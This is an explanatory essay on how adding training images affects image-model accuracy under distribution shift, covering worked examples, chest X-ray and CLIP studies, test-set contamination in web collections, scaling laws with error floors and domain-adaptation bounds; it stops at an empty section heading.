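Adding images can make a network less accurate. Suppose a developer has 1,000 photographs of horses and 1,000 of donkeys, half of each taken on grass and half on sand. A network learns to tell them apart by shape and is right 90% of the time. The developer then adds 8,000 photographs from a horse-racing website, all taken on grass.

The enlarged collection has 8,500 horses and 500 donkeys on grass. If the network went by shape, it would mistake 10% of those horses, or 850, for donkeys and correctly recognise 450 of the donkeys. So an animal on grass that looks like a donkey is now more likely to be a horse than a donkey. Unless the network gets better at telling them apart by shape, it makes the fewest training errors by labelling every animal on grass a horse.

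| Images | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Horses on grass | 10% | 0% |
| Donkeys on grass | 10% | 100% |
| Either animal on sand | 10% | 10% |
| In use, with all four combinations equally common | 10% | 30% |
| New images in the same mix as the enlarged collection | 10% | 6% |

The developer now has five times as many images, but the error in use has tripled. Testing on a random sample held out from the enlarged collection would show an improvement.

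Whether this happens depends on how hard it is to tell horses from donkeys by shape. If the network could judge shape correctly 99% of the time, only 85 of the horses on grass would look like donkeys, compared with 495 of the donkeys, so the network would make fewer errors by relying on shape. The racing photographs might even help it reach that accuracy by teaching it more about horses.

*When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found the same kind of harm in chest X-rays. The study used four public collections, each from a different source, and nine diagnostic labels. For each label, the researchers trained one network on one hospital's X-rays and another on those plus a second hospital's, then tested both networks on X-rays from both hospitals. They measured accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease at each hospital, and recorded the lowest of the four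 results.

Adding X-rays from the second hospital lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group in 47 of 108 cases (43%), even though half of the groups in the test came from that hospital. With the total number of X-rays held constant, the share rose to 51%, so the extra images had helped somewhat.

A network can use the hospital as a cue to the diagnosis, just as it can use the grass in a photo as a cue to the animal. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the X-rays in one collection and 1.3% in another, and a network given only an eight-by-eight-pixel square from the centre of an X-ray identified which of four hospitals it came from 73% of the time. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from the hospital and fell for the others. Consistent with the example of the horses and donkeys, adding the second hospital's data almost always helped networks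 recognise enlarged hearts, which were easier for them to recognise than pneumonia, but rarely helped with pneumonia.

Compton and colleagues also tried removing X-rays of healthy patients until the disease was equally common at both hospitals. The balanced mixture did better than the unbalanced one in 45 of the 47 cases, but it beat training on one hospital in only 33 of them.

Worst-group accuracy is a demanding measure, and an earlier team that looked at average accuracy found that combining data from two hospitals helped. Worst-group accuracy also depends on how readily a network diagnoses disease. Adding a hospital with few cases makes a network diagnose disease less often, which lowers its accuracy for sick patients even if it has learned no false link between the hospital and disease. Developers might therefore remove part of the harm by adjusting the threshold for a diagnosis.

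Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, looked for a way to tell in advance which data sources will help. They used intensive care records instead of images, with 1,500 patients from each of 12 hospitals, and predicted which patients would die. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. For one hospital, a model trained on its own records scored 0.842. Adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised the score to 0.855, and adding records from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

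The researchers measured similarity by training a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart, much like "Name That Dataset". The harder the records were to tell apart, the better a model trained at one hospital tended to do at the other, but the correlation was only 0.30. The type of model also mattered. For another hospital, adding training records from the three least similar hospitals slightly improved a neural network.

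### Backgrounds in web-scale collections

A model trained on hundreds of millions of images can also rely on an animal's usual surroundings to recognise it. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a test made from wildlife photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The photographs of each animal are split into two groups, one with a common background and one with an unusual but plausible background. CLIP recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. Similar drops appeared in CLIP models with various networks and training sets, while the same backgrounds had little effect on models trained on ImageNet.

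The comparison with ImageNet models is less damaging to CLIP than it looks. The team designed CounterAnimal to challenge CLIP, so results on it may overstate how well other models do, as results on ImageNet-A do. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) adds that reliance on backgrounds can't explain the whole drop in accuracy for at least some CLIP models. A polar bear on grass may also be thinner, dirtier or further from the camera than one on snow.

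Results from other tests are mixed. *Waterbirds* consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of the waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. A modified version of CLIP trained on only 12 million pairs depended less on the background, though the modifications may explain that. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP models handled accidental cues better than simple classifiers did, and that larger CLIP models handled them better than smaller ones. Wang, Lin and colleagues also report that larger networks and better training data reduced the drops on CounterAnimal. Training on hundreds of millions of web images has not removed the dependence on backgrounds, but none of these results show that adding images made it worse.

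### Variety is hard to specify in advance

Supporters of larger collections can accept most of these findings and still recommend collecting as much as possible. To choose images well, developers must know what variety their system will need, and often they don't. Which of Nguyen and colleagues' six sources worked best depended on the test, and *InfCLIP* needed a target set. When developers can't foresee the conditions their system will face, collecting indiscriminately from many places is one way to include them.

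Automatic selection does not avoid this, because it depends on how an existing model scores images. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026) found that choosing computer-generated images by how well CLIP matched them to their labels favoured typical examples and reduced variety. According to *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026), OpenAI's CLIP does worse on recent images than on older ones, and datasets filtered with it inherit such limits. Google DeepMind's study using 100 billion images also found that quality filters can reduce cultural variety.

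The advantage of filtering may also shrink as developers use more computing power. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), an unfiltered pool of web text was the worst training set for models trained with little computing power and the best for those trained with the most. The unfiltered pool overtook the filtered sets sooner for larger models. Models evidently still learned something from low-quality text. The experiments did not include images, and a small filtered image set might keep its advantage for longer.

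Ramanujan and colleagues' advice lies between the two positions. They suggest finding a few sources that work well for the task and then collecting as many images as possible from those, since finding new sources takes more time than drawing on old ones. Following this advice means testing whether a source works well, which requires at least a few images from the conditions of use.

Knowing which conditions to look for can greatly reduce the number of images a developer needs to collect. If a condition appears in one web image in a million, getting 1,000 examples by collecting at random takes about a billion images, but a developer who knows about the condition can photograph it 1,000 times.

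## Whether the test conditions are really unseen

A developer can photograph a missing condition only after noticing that it is missing, which is hard in a collection of hundreds of millions of web images. The standard tests of distribution shift may not reveal the gaps, because their images differ from ImageNet but not necessarily from those in a web collection. For example, the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch were found through Google, so a dataset gathered from the web could already include them.

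In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured how similar test images were to those in ImageNet's training set and in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web. For each test image, they looked for the closest match in each dataset. To compare two images, they used a CLIP network to turn each into a list of numbers, then measured how closely the lists point in the same direction. A score near 1 means that the images are almost identical in content and style.

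| Test set | Closest match is in LAION-400M | Near-duplicates in LAION-400M | Near-duplicates in ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 97.9% of images | 1,553 | 18 |
| ImageNet-R | 87.9% | 297 | 104 |
| ObjectNet | 63.2% | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.4% | 5 | 10 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 39.0% | 24 | 10 |
| Standard ImageNet test | 16.8% | 70 | 1,336 |

LAION-400M is about 300 times as large as ImageNet, so it has far more chances to contain a close match to any given test image. Most images in the standard test still have their closest match in ImageNet, but nearly all the sketches have theirs in LAION-400M.

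### Copies and shared styles

Test images can be familiar in two ways. Sample contamination means the training set contains copies or near-copies of particular test images. Domain contamination means it contains other images from the same domain, such as a sketch of a teapot when the test shows a sketch of a violin. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, drew this distinction.

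The 1,553 near-duplicates make up 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch, so they could add at most about three points to CLIP's score, even if it got every one right purely from memory. Training images that closely resemble the test sketches without being copies could matter more. In the 2023 study, CLIP correctly classified about 35% of the sketches that had no similar picture in the training set and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. But this is only a correlation, and sketches with many similar pictures online may be clear drawings of common things, which would be easier to classify anyway.

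### Removing the closest matches

To find out how much close matches contribute, the 2023 team deleted them and retrained CLIP. They started with 200 million LAION images, with duplicates already removed, and added ImageNet's training set. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet picture, then deleted every LAION image that resembled the sketch more closely. Afterwards, no test sketch had a closer match in the training set than ImageNet provided.

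The procedure removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The pruned model scored 68.3% on the standard test, and the trend among ImageNet models predicts about 14% on sketches at that level. Its effective robustness was therefore still about 31 points, compared with about 36 before the pruning. (An ImageNet model can do better than 14% by being more accurate overall. A ResNet-101 with a standard accuracy of 77.2% got 27.6% of the sketches right.)

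For ImageNet-R, the same procedure removed 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. For ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, it removed fewer than 300,000 images each, and accuracy hardly changed.

The team concluded that similarity to the test images was not the main reason for CLIP's results, and that CLIP had used the scale and diversity of its data to learn features that apply more widely. They acknowledged that their experiment left many sketches in the training data, because it deleted only the pictures most like the test sketches. Removing every sketch would require a program that could recognise sketches reliably.

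### Removing every drawing

The 2024 study built such a program. One researcher sorted 19,000 random LAION images into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases, mainly by texture. Images with the fine texture of real things counted as natural, while those with flat or simplified texture, such as drawings, paintings and cartoons, counted as renditions. The team trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and set them so that 98% of the validation images assigned to each group belonged there. From the 200 million images, the team kept 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, and left out everything doubtful.

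The researchers also cleaned the test sets. In a sample of 1,000 pictures from a standard test set of paintings, 101 were photographs. A model that had never seen a painting could therefore score points on that set by recognising photographs.

The team then trained CLIP models of the same design on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy over five cleaned sets of natural images and seven cleaned sets of renditions.

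| Training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions raised that accuracy above its original level and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to unseen domains.

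The comparison is imperfect because the team did not check that the natural images and the renditions showed the same kinds of object. The model trained on natural images may therefore have lacked examples of some things that people draw more often than they photograph. But it did slightly better than the random-sample model on natural tests, so a general shortage of object types is unlikely. The filter also made some mistakes. If only 1% of the 57 million images were really renditions, the model would have seen 570,000 of them, nearly half as many pictures as ImageNet contains, and 17.8% would overstate what a model learns from natural images alone.

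### Why both results can be true

The two studies removed different images. The 2023 team pruned its training set against all six tests, but when the 2024 team ran its classifiers on the pruned set, it found at least 11 million renditions remaining, out of about 16 million before pruning. The random sample of 57 million images in the table contains only an estimated 4.5 to 8 million renditions. So the pruned 2023 model was probably trained on more renditions than the 2024 model that did well on them.

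A count from the 2023 paper supports this. Even after the pruning for ImageNet-Sketch, 8.9 million training images came within 10% of the similarity cut-off, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. The pruning had equalised the distance to the closest match, but not the number of fairly close matches.

The experiments' results are therefore consistent. CLIP can recognise a test sketch without having trained on near-copies of it, but it must have trained on drawings of some sort to reach its usual accuracy. The 44.8% score therefore didn't measure performance on an unseen kind of picture, though the 2023 conclusion that scale and diversity matter still holds if "diversity" includes millions of drawings.

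This is a problem only for people who use the sketch score to predict error in conditions the web doesn't cover. People who need a system that reads sketches still benefit, because a web collection includes sketches and a model trained on it makes fewer mistakes with them.

Drawings in the training data do not explain CLIP's advantage on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, which consist of photographs. On these tests, models trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on the full mix. Training photographs taken from odd angles might explain the advantage, but neither study tried to remove them.

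### How much natural images help with drawings

The model trained on natural images scored 17.8% on the rendition tests. Guessing would score under 1%, since each test has between 200 and 1,000 classes, so the model had learned a good deal about drawings from natural images. It still got 82% of the drawings wrong, compared with 60% for the model trained on the random sample.

The team repeated the comparison with 4, 16, 30 and 45 million images. At every size, the model trained on natural images had about 0.4 times the accuracy of the mixed model on most rendition tests. Adding natural images can still help when this ratio stays constant. For example, if the mixed model's accuracy rises from 10% to 40% as the collection grows, the natural-image model's accuracy rises from 4% to 16%, although the gap between them widens from 6 points to 24.

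If the ratio stayed at 0.4 for collections of any size, a model trained only on natural images could never get more than 40% of the drawings right, because the model trained on a mix of images can't exceed 100%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues see no sign that their findings would change at larger sizes. But their experiments cover a 14-fold range of sizes, and the collections used to train current models are tens or hundreds of times larger than their biggest one.

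The team also added renditions to natural-image collections of various sizes. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings. The best ratio of renditions to natural images is unclear, because the paper's text gives a range of 1:3 to 1:1 while the caption of the results figure gives 1:1 to 3:1.

### Other styles as a partial substitute

A training set that contains paintings and clip art but no sketches falls between one with no drawings and one with many sketches. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, using small CLIP models and training sets of similar size.

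| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only natural images | 19.5% |
| Natural images, clip art, paintings, infographics and quick doodles | 30.1% |
| All of these plus sketches, including the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on the other styles closed about 43% of the gap without any images from the sketch collection. This is better evidence for variety than the mixtures of web sources that Nguyen and colleagues tried, because here the researchers controlled which styles were in the training set. Some styles helped much more than others, and a few slightly reduced accuracy. Clip art and doodles have a lot in common with sketches, so the sketches were only partly unseen. When doodles were the missing style, even the varied training set did not prepare the models for them. Kempf and colleagues traced this to the models' internal processing of doodles, which had little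 in common with their processing of the other styles.

Having similar images in training doesn't guarantee success either. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP models fine-tuned on some domains and tested on another. They found images from the supposedly unseen domains in LAION-400M, but the similarity between a test image and its closest match there predicted accuracy only weakly. Accuracy depended much more on how closely CLIP had matched the image to its class name before fine-tuning. It was close to zero for the worst-matched images and nearly perfect for the best-matched.

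That is partly expected, since CLIP could usually already classify the well-matched images. But none of the fine-tuning methods, including those with the best overall scores, did well on the poorly matched images. The high overall scores came mostly from what the original model had already learned.

### Which test counts as familiar?

Contamination also affects effective robustness, which researchers have usually calculated with ImageNet as the familiar test, even for models trained on other collections. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that this choice can reverse the result when comparing models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, the Flickr collection. On the shifted test, ImageNet-V2, the YFCC models mostly looked more robust when ImageNet was the familiar test,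 while the ImageNet models did when the familiar test was drawn from YFCC.

Their solution is to use both familiar tests at once. For models trained on LAION, they made a second test by finding LAION images whose captions matched ImageNet classes, and predicted shifted accuracy from the two scores together:

logit(predicted shifted accuracy) = w₁ × logit(ImageNet accuracy) + w₂ × logit(LAION accuracy) + b.

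Here logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of success. The team fitted w₁, w₂ and b to about a hundred models trained on ImageNet, LAION or a mixture of the two, then applied the formula to OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP trained on LAION.

| Shifted test | OpenCLIP's effective robustness, ImageNet only | With both familiar tests |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | +38.9 points | −1.3 points |
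| ImageNet-R | +39.8 | +7.5 |
| ObjectNet | +6.9 | −1.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | +4.7 | +0.4 |

OpenCLIP gets exactly as many sketches right as before, but nearly all of its apparent robustness disappears because the predicted accuracy has changed. Roughly a tenth of LAION consists of renditions, so the LAION test presumably includes some, which raises the "familiar" score of a model that is good at drawings. The result fits the view that OpenCLIP's advantage comes from covering more conditions.

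### Tests built for models trained on the web

One response is to build tests around the weaknesses of web-trained models, as Wang and colleagues did with CounterAnimal. But natural photographs can be unfamiliar in several ways at once. *Concept Regions Matter*, a 2025 paper, examined which parts of the picture CLIP relied on. It attributed CLIP's lower accuracy on CounterAnimal mainly to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar animals, and gave background a smaller role than Wang and colleagues had.

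Artificial distortions avoid that difficulty because researchers can apply them to photographs that a model otherwise recognises. The blur and noise in ImageNet-C were new to models trained on clean ImageNet pictures. But in *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found similar effects among LAION's images, so a low error on ImageNet-C no longer shows that a model can handle something new. They designed six stranger distortions, each at five strengths, and applied them to photographs from 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "boat".

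The LAION-C paper offers two measurements as evidence that its distortions are rarer on the web than those in ImageNet-C. By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C is about 40. Models also make many more errors on LAION-C, though this is weaker evidence, because a common distortion can also be hard. Some of the distortions resemble photo mosaics and "glitch art", which exist online, so the distortions are probably rare in web collections rather than absent.

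Nineteen students took the same test in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. The table compares them with an ordinary ImageNet network and with the highest-scoring model, a very large network called EVA. Random guessing would score about 6%.

| Distortion | ResNet-50 | EVA | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles replaced by other photographs of similar colour | 28.0% | 48.8% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
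| Picture redrawn in short vertical lines | 18.8% | 53.6% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Sections shifted sideways and colours displaced | 20.8% | 70.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Brightness altered in a checkerboard pattern | 23.4% | 97.2% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| Circles, stars and other shapes drawn on top | 21.2% | 81.0% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
| Small patches of other photographs stuck on top | 7.0% | 53.4% | 29.1% | 35.7% |
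| Average | 19.9% | 67.5% | 47.0% | 55.2% |

Each person saw only two of the distortions, so the last column combines different people. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, averaged 54.1%, about as high as the best-scoring people.

EVA's lead over people comes mostly from the last three distortions. On the first three, which break up the picture's outlines and textures, it did about as well as the average person. In the hardest pictures with patches, more than 90% of the object is hidden, and Li and colleagues suspect that models were identifying it from what remained of the background. They also suggest that some models benefited from being trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, which would make covered objects more familiar to them.

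These results are evidence against the idea that models have improved only because they had seen the test conditions before. The best models make less than half as many errors as the ResNet-50 on distortions that few of their training images can have contained. But the LAION-C results can't show that the number of training images caused the improvement. Among models pre-trained on LAION, a small network scored 36.4% and a much larger one 57.3%. Another small network, pre-trained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21K, scored 47.1%, although it also divided pictures into finer pieces than the small LAION network did.

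The models' mistakes also differ from people's. Li and colleagues measured the overlap with a score called error consistency,

κ = (p − q) / (1 − q),

where p is the share of pictures on which a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and q is the share expected by chance. If each gets 60% right, chance alone gives 0.6² + 0.4², or 52% agreement, and actual agreement of 71% would make κ about 0.4. None of the models scored much higher than that, so a person looking at a distorted picture would be a poor judge of whether a model could read it. A 2026 comparison of 31 models with people, *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, uses older distortions such as noise and altered contrast, so it can't show whether newer models do better on effects that are rare online.

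To check that the distorted pictures were still readable, Li and colleagues took the large LAION network, already trained on about two billion web images, and fine-tuned it on 336,000 images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 88% on average, and from 51% to 94% on the pictures redrawn in vertical lines.

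## How fast error falls as images are added, and where it stops falling

The large LAION network improved sharply once it had trained on the distortions in the test. More images of the kinds a collection already contains usually bring slower gains, which researchers often describe with a power law with a floor:

error = A × n^(−c) + E.

Here n is the number of training images, E is the error floor, and A and c are constants that researchers fit to their results. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies the part of the error above the floor by 10^(−c). If c is 0.3, that part halves. If c is 0.1, it falls by only about a fifth, and halving it takes about 1,000 times as many images.

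A floor can have several causes. Some images are too blurred for anyone to classify, some test labels are wrong, and a network may be too small to benefit from more data. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026), which deals with heart recordings instead of images, allows for the size of the network with the formula

loss = E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β),

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training recordings. If only D grows, the loss approaches E + A × N^(−α), so a small network has a higher floor than a large one. The researchers fit the formula separately to in-distribution and out-of-distribution recordings, which gives each its own floor.

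### Missing conditions and rare ones

Conditions missing from the collection can also create a floor. Suppose a system spends 90% of its time in conditions the collection covers, where its error is 10% after training on a million images and falls as n^(−0.3), with n the number of training images. It spends the other 10% in conditions that never occur in the source of those images, and its error there stays at 50% however many images the developers add.

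| Training images | Error in covered conditions | Error in missing conditions | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 50% | 14% |
| 100 million | 2.5% | 50% | 7.3% |
| 10 billion | 0.6% | 50% | 5.6% |
| No limit | 0% | 50% | 5% |

The first hundredfold increase in images almost halves the total error, and the second lowers it by less than two percentage points. With 10 billion images, nine in ten errors come from the missing conditions. A test set from the same source as the training images would show an error of 0.6%, about a ninth of the true rate. Adding more images from that source could then lower the total error by at most 0.6 points, while adding photographs of the missing conditions would lower it by a full point if they reduced the error there from 50% to 40%.

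The example assumes that the added images don't reduce error in the missing conditions, which may be too pessimistic. Models trained only on natural images got better at recognizing drawings as their training sets grew. If the 50% error in the missing conditions fell as n^(−0.05), it would be about 32% with 10 billion images, and the total error would be 3.7%. The error would then have no floor, but each tenfold increase in images would lower the error in the missing conditions by only 11%. Such a slow decline is easy to mistake for a floor in an experiment that covers a small range of dataset sizes.

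Unlike a missing condition, a rare one gains examples as the collection grows. If a condition appears in one image per million, a collection of 400 million images has about 400 examples of it and a collection of 100 billion has about 100,000. If error in that condition also falls in proportion to the number of examples raised to the power −0.3, it is about four fifths lower with the larger collection.

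### A bound on error in a new population

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a model can do in a new population. For a task with two possible answers, and a model h chosen from some family of models,

error of h in the new population ≤ error of h in the source + ½d + λ.

The distance d measures how differently models in the family can behave in the two populations. Any two models disagree with each other at some rate on source images and at some rate on new ones, and half of d is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors in the two populations that a single model in the family can achieve. It is large if the same picture needs different labels in the two places, for example if one country's labellers call a soccer ball a football and the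 other's do not.

More images from the source can reduce a model's error there, but they don't change d or λ. Developers can estimate d from unlabelled images of both populations, and more images only make that estimate more precise. A larger network may reduce λ because it can fit both populations at once, but it can also increase d because it belongs to a richer family of models.

In the example above, nine tenths of the system's use matches the source, so half of d is at most 0.1. With 10 billion images, the bound is 0.6% + 10% + λ, or at least 10.6%, while the actual error is 5.6%.

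For many real shifts, the bound is far looser. Ben-David and colleagues describe estimating the distance by training a classifier to distinguish source images from new ones, as in "Name That Dataset". If the classifier is right 95% of the time on equal numbers of each, half of d is about 0.9 or more, and the bound allows an error above 90%. Networks can distinguish chest X-ray collections more than 99% of the time, so in such cases the bound guarantees almost nothing. But the bound is only an upper limit, and a model may do well in a population that is easy to distinguish from its training source, because the differences may not matter for its task.

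### One, ten and a hundred billion images

The best evidence on very large collections comes from Google DeepMind experiments by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks on collections of 1, 10 and 100 billion images that differed only in size. Every network processed 100 billion examples, so those trained on the smallest collection went through it 100 times, while those trained on the largest went through it once. Because training length was the same, any difference in error comes from the number of distinct images.

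Two of their test collections, Dollar Street and GeoDE, show household items from many parts of the world. The networks had to identify the objects and, given ten labelled examples for each place, where the photographs came from. In another test, they had to match photographs to captions in 36 languages. The table shows error rates for the largest network.

| Task | 1 billion images | 10 billion | 100 billion |
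|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in ImageNet | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Objects in GeoDE | 6.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Objects in Dollar Street | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Place of origin, Dollar Street | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Region of origin, GeoDE | 54.6% | 47.6% | 44.7% |
| Finding the German caption | 29.2% | 22.8% | 21.9% |
| Finding the Bengali caption | 88.2% | 61.2% | 56.7% |

Increasing the dataset from 1 to 10 billion images reduced error on ImageNet by four percentage points, and increasing it to 100 billion reduced error by less than one more. The difference between 10 and 100 billion was not statistically significant across the standard benchmarks, but it was on tests of cultural diversity, where the largest gains were in identifying an image's place of origin. Wang and colleagues attribute those gains partly to rare cultural concepts, which appear often enough for a model to learn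 them only in very large datasets.

The captions show the same pattern. Bengali makes up 0.113% of the data, or about 1.1 million examples in the smallest collection and 113 million in the largest. Error fell by 31 points for Bengali and 7 for German, with most of the drop in each language coming from the first tenfold increase in data.

Accuracy at naming the objects in Dollar Street improved much more slowly, by 2.6 points for a hundredfold increase in images. The extra images also did not narrow the gap between poorer and richer homes. The largest network's accuracy was about 32 points lower for the lowest income group than for the highest, whichever collection it had trained on.

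### How firm is the floor?

Wang and colleagues fitted a power law with a floor to the errors on Dollar Street objects. Their curves show how error falls as a network processes more examples from one collection, including repeats, so the floor estimates the error that would remain after unlimited training on that collection. For the largest network, the estimated floors were 43.9%, 44.2% and 44.1% for the three collections, so having 100 times as many distinct images did not lower the floor. For naming a Dollar Street photograph's place of origin, however, the floor fell from 61.0% to 56.4% and then 52.5%.

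The floor also depends on the size of the network, so it is partly due to the model and not only the images. With the full 100 billion images, the floor was 49.7% for the smallest network, 46.2% for the middle one and 44.1% for the largest.

Extrapolating from the sizes of the three collections would be even less certain. A power law fitted to the largest network's Dollar Street errors (50.0%, 48.6% and 47.4%) levels off at about 40%. Raising the last figure by half a point would move that floor to about 47%, while lowering it by half a point would remove any sign of a floor, because the errors would then be falling faster with each tenfold increase in images.

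The scoring may also account for some of the remaining error. To test object recognition on Dollar Street, Wang and colleagues matched 96 of its topics to ImageNet classes. Where a topic and a class correspond only loosely, a sensible answer can count as wrong, and more training images will not fix that. The same network got fewer than 5% of the objects wrong in GeoDE, whose photographs come from six regions of the world, so geographic variety does not by itself produce an error near 50%. Nobody removed the kinds of home in Dollar Street from the training data, so these results concern conditions that may be rare on the web, not conditions known to be missing from the training data.

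The carmaker Xpeng reported in *TuringViT* (June 2026) that its image model was still improving predictably as its training set grew and was "far from saturated". This is compatible with the small gains on ImageNet beyond 10 billion images, because Xpeng used about 850 million image-text pairs, fewer than Wang and colleagues' smallest collection, and had selected them and rewritten their captions.

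However, selection can leave fewer examples of rare conditions, even when the total number of images is the same, if the filter tends to discard unfamiliar scenes. Wang and colleagues compared three English-language collections of 5 billion image-text pairs: a random sample, a set chosen by a CLIP model, and a set chosen by a filter they trained themselves. The CLIP-filtered set gave the best results on standard tests such as ImageNet, but both filtered sets did worse than the random sample on cultural diversity.

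Researchers can also make rare material more common in the training mix without collecting more data. When Wang and colleagues raised each of seven rare languages to 1% of the mix, results improved in those languages and got slightly worse in the common ones. For Maori, the rarest of the seven, this meant a thousandfold increase in frequency, all from repeating existing examples.

### Counting the examples of each concept

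For any one object, the number of pictures that show it matters more than the collection's total size. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of food or animal, occurred in five web collections. They counted an image only if its caption mentioned the concept and tagging software found it in the picture. They compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 models that generate images from text.

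For the CLIP models, accuracy on a concept rose roughly with the logarithm of its number of examples, so each equal gain requires multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. Sun and colleagues had found a similar pattern for whole collections. If each tenfold increase in examples added 10 points, a concept that appears once per million images would gain about 24 points as the collection grew from 400 million to 100 billion images. The logarithmic pattern must eventually end because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and it doesn't apply to a concept with no examples because zero has no logarithm.

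Common concepts might be easier to recognise, or have more near-copies of the test images in the training data. To check the second possibility, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a collection of 200 million. Accuracy dropped sharply but was still higher for concepts with more examples. The trend also held for models trained entirely on computer-generated images and captions. Differences in difficulty are harder to rule out when comparing different concepts. Wang and colleagues' random samples avoid that problem because Bengali is the same language in all three collections and only the number of examples changes.

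In every collection, a large share of the concepts were rare, and the same concepts tended to be rare across collections. Adding a second web collection may therefore do little to fill the gaps in the first. Udandarao and colleagues built *Let It Wag!*, a test set of rare concepts, and models did significantly worse on it, including some trained on billions of images.

Models can fail to learn about common sights that people don't mention in captions. Someone who posts a picture of a dog in a park, for example, seldom writes that there is one dog and that it is to the left of a bench. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) tested 32 OpenCLIP models, trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion image-caption pairs, on counting, spatial relations, negation and time. All were far less accurate than people. They did relatively well at counting, and captions mention numbers much more often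 than the other three. The paper concludes that reaching human performance this way would take an intractable amount of data or an intractably large model. This conclusion extrapolates from slow improvement up to 2 billion pairs, but it is still a good reason to expect little benefit from more captions of the same kind.

### Predicting shifted accuracy from familiar accuracy

Developers can usually measure how error falls on images from their own source. Whether they can infer the error on images from elsewhere depends on how closely the two errors are correlated. Miller, Taori and colleagues (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021) trained or collected more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on images like those it was trained on against its accuracy on shifted images, using the bell-curve scale z from Nguyen and colleagues' formula.

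On many shifts the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in shifted accuracy among 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. When the team trained networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the training set, the networks moved along the line without leaving it. The same was true of satellite images and three other shifts. This suggests that Taori and colleagues' result with subsets of ImageNet is a common pattern.

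Miller and colleagues contrast these lines with bounds like the one from Ben-David and colleagues. Such a bound can predict accuracy on shifted data precisely only when that accuracy is nearly equal to accuracy on familiar data. In these experiments, accuracy on shifted data was often much lower but still highly predictable.

Miller and colleagues analysed a simple problem to see how a line could arise. In it, two classes form two round clouds of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and the width of the clouds by γ, then moves the centres in a random direction. With many dimensions, the random movement hardly matters, and the result has the same form as Nguyen and colleagues' formula, with a slope of α/γ.

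In their simulation, the slope is 0.7, so a 10% error in familiar conditions corresponds to about 18% in shifted conditions, 1% to about 5%, and 0.1% to about 1.5%. Shifted error keeps falling towards zero rather than levelling off as it does in the example with missing conditions. The simulation makes every image somewhat harder, while in the example a tenth of the images become impossible to classify better than by guessing and the rest don't change.

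We can't tell from the measured lines which picture is more accurate. Even the best model in the 2025 comparison misclassified about 17% of ImageNet-V2 images, and at that error rate a floor of 5% would hardly bend the line. ImageNet-V2 also differs only mildly from ImageNet.

### Shifts with no line

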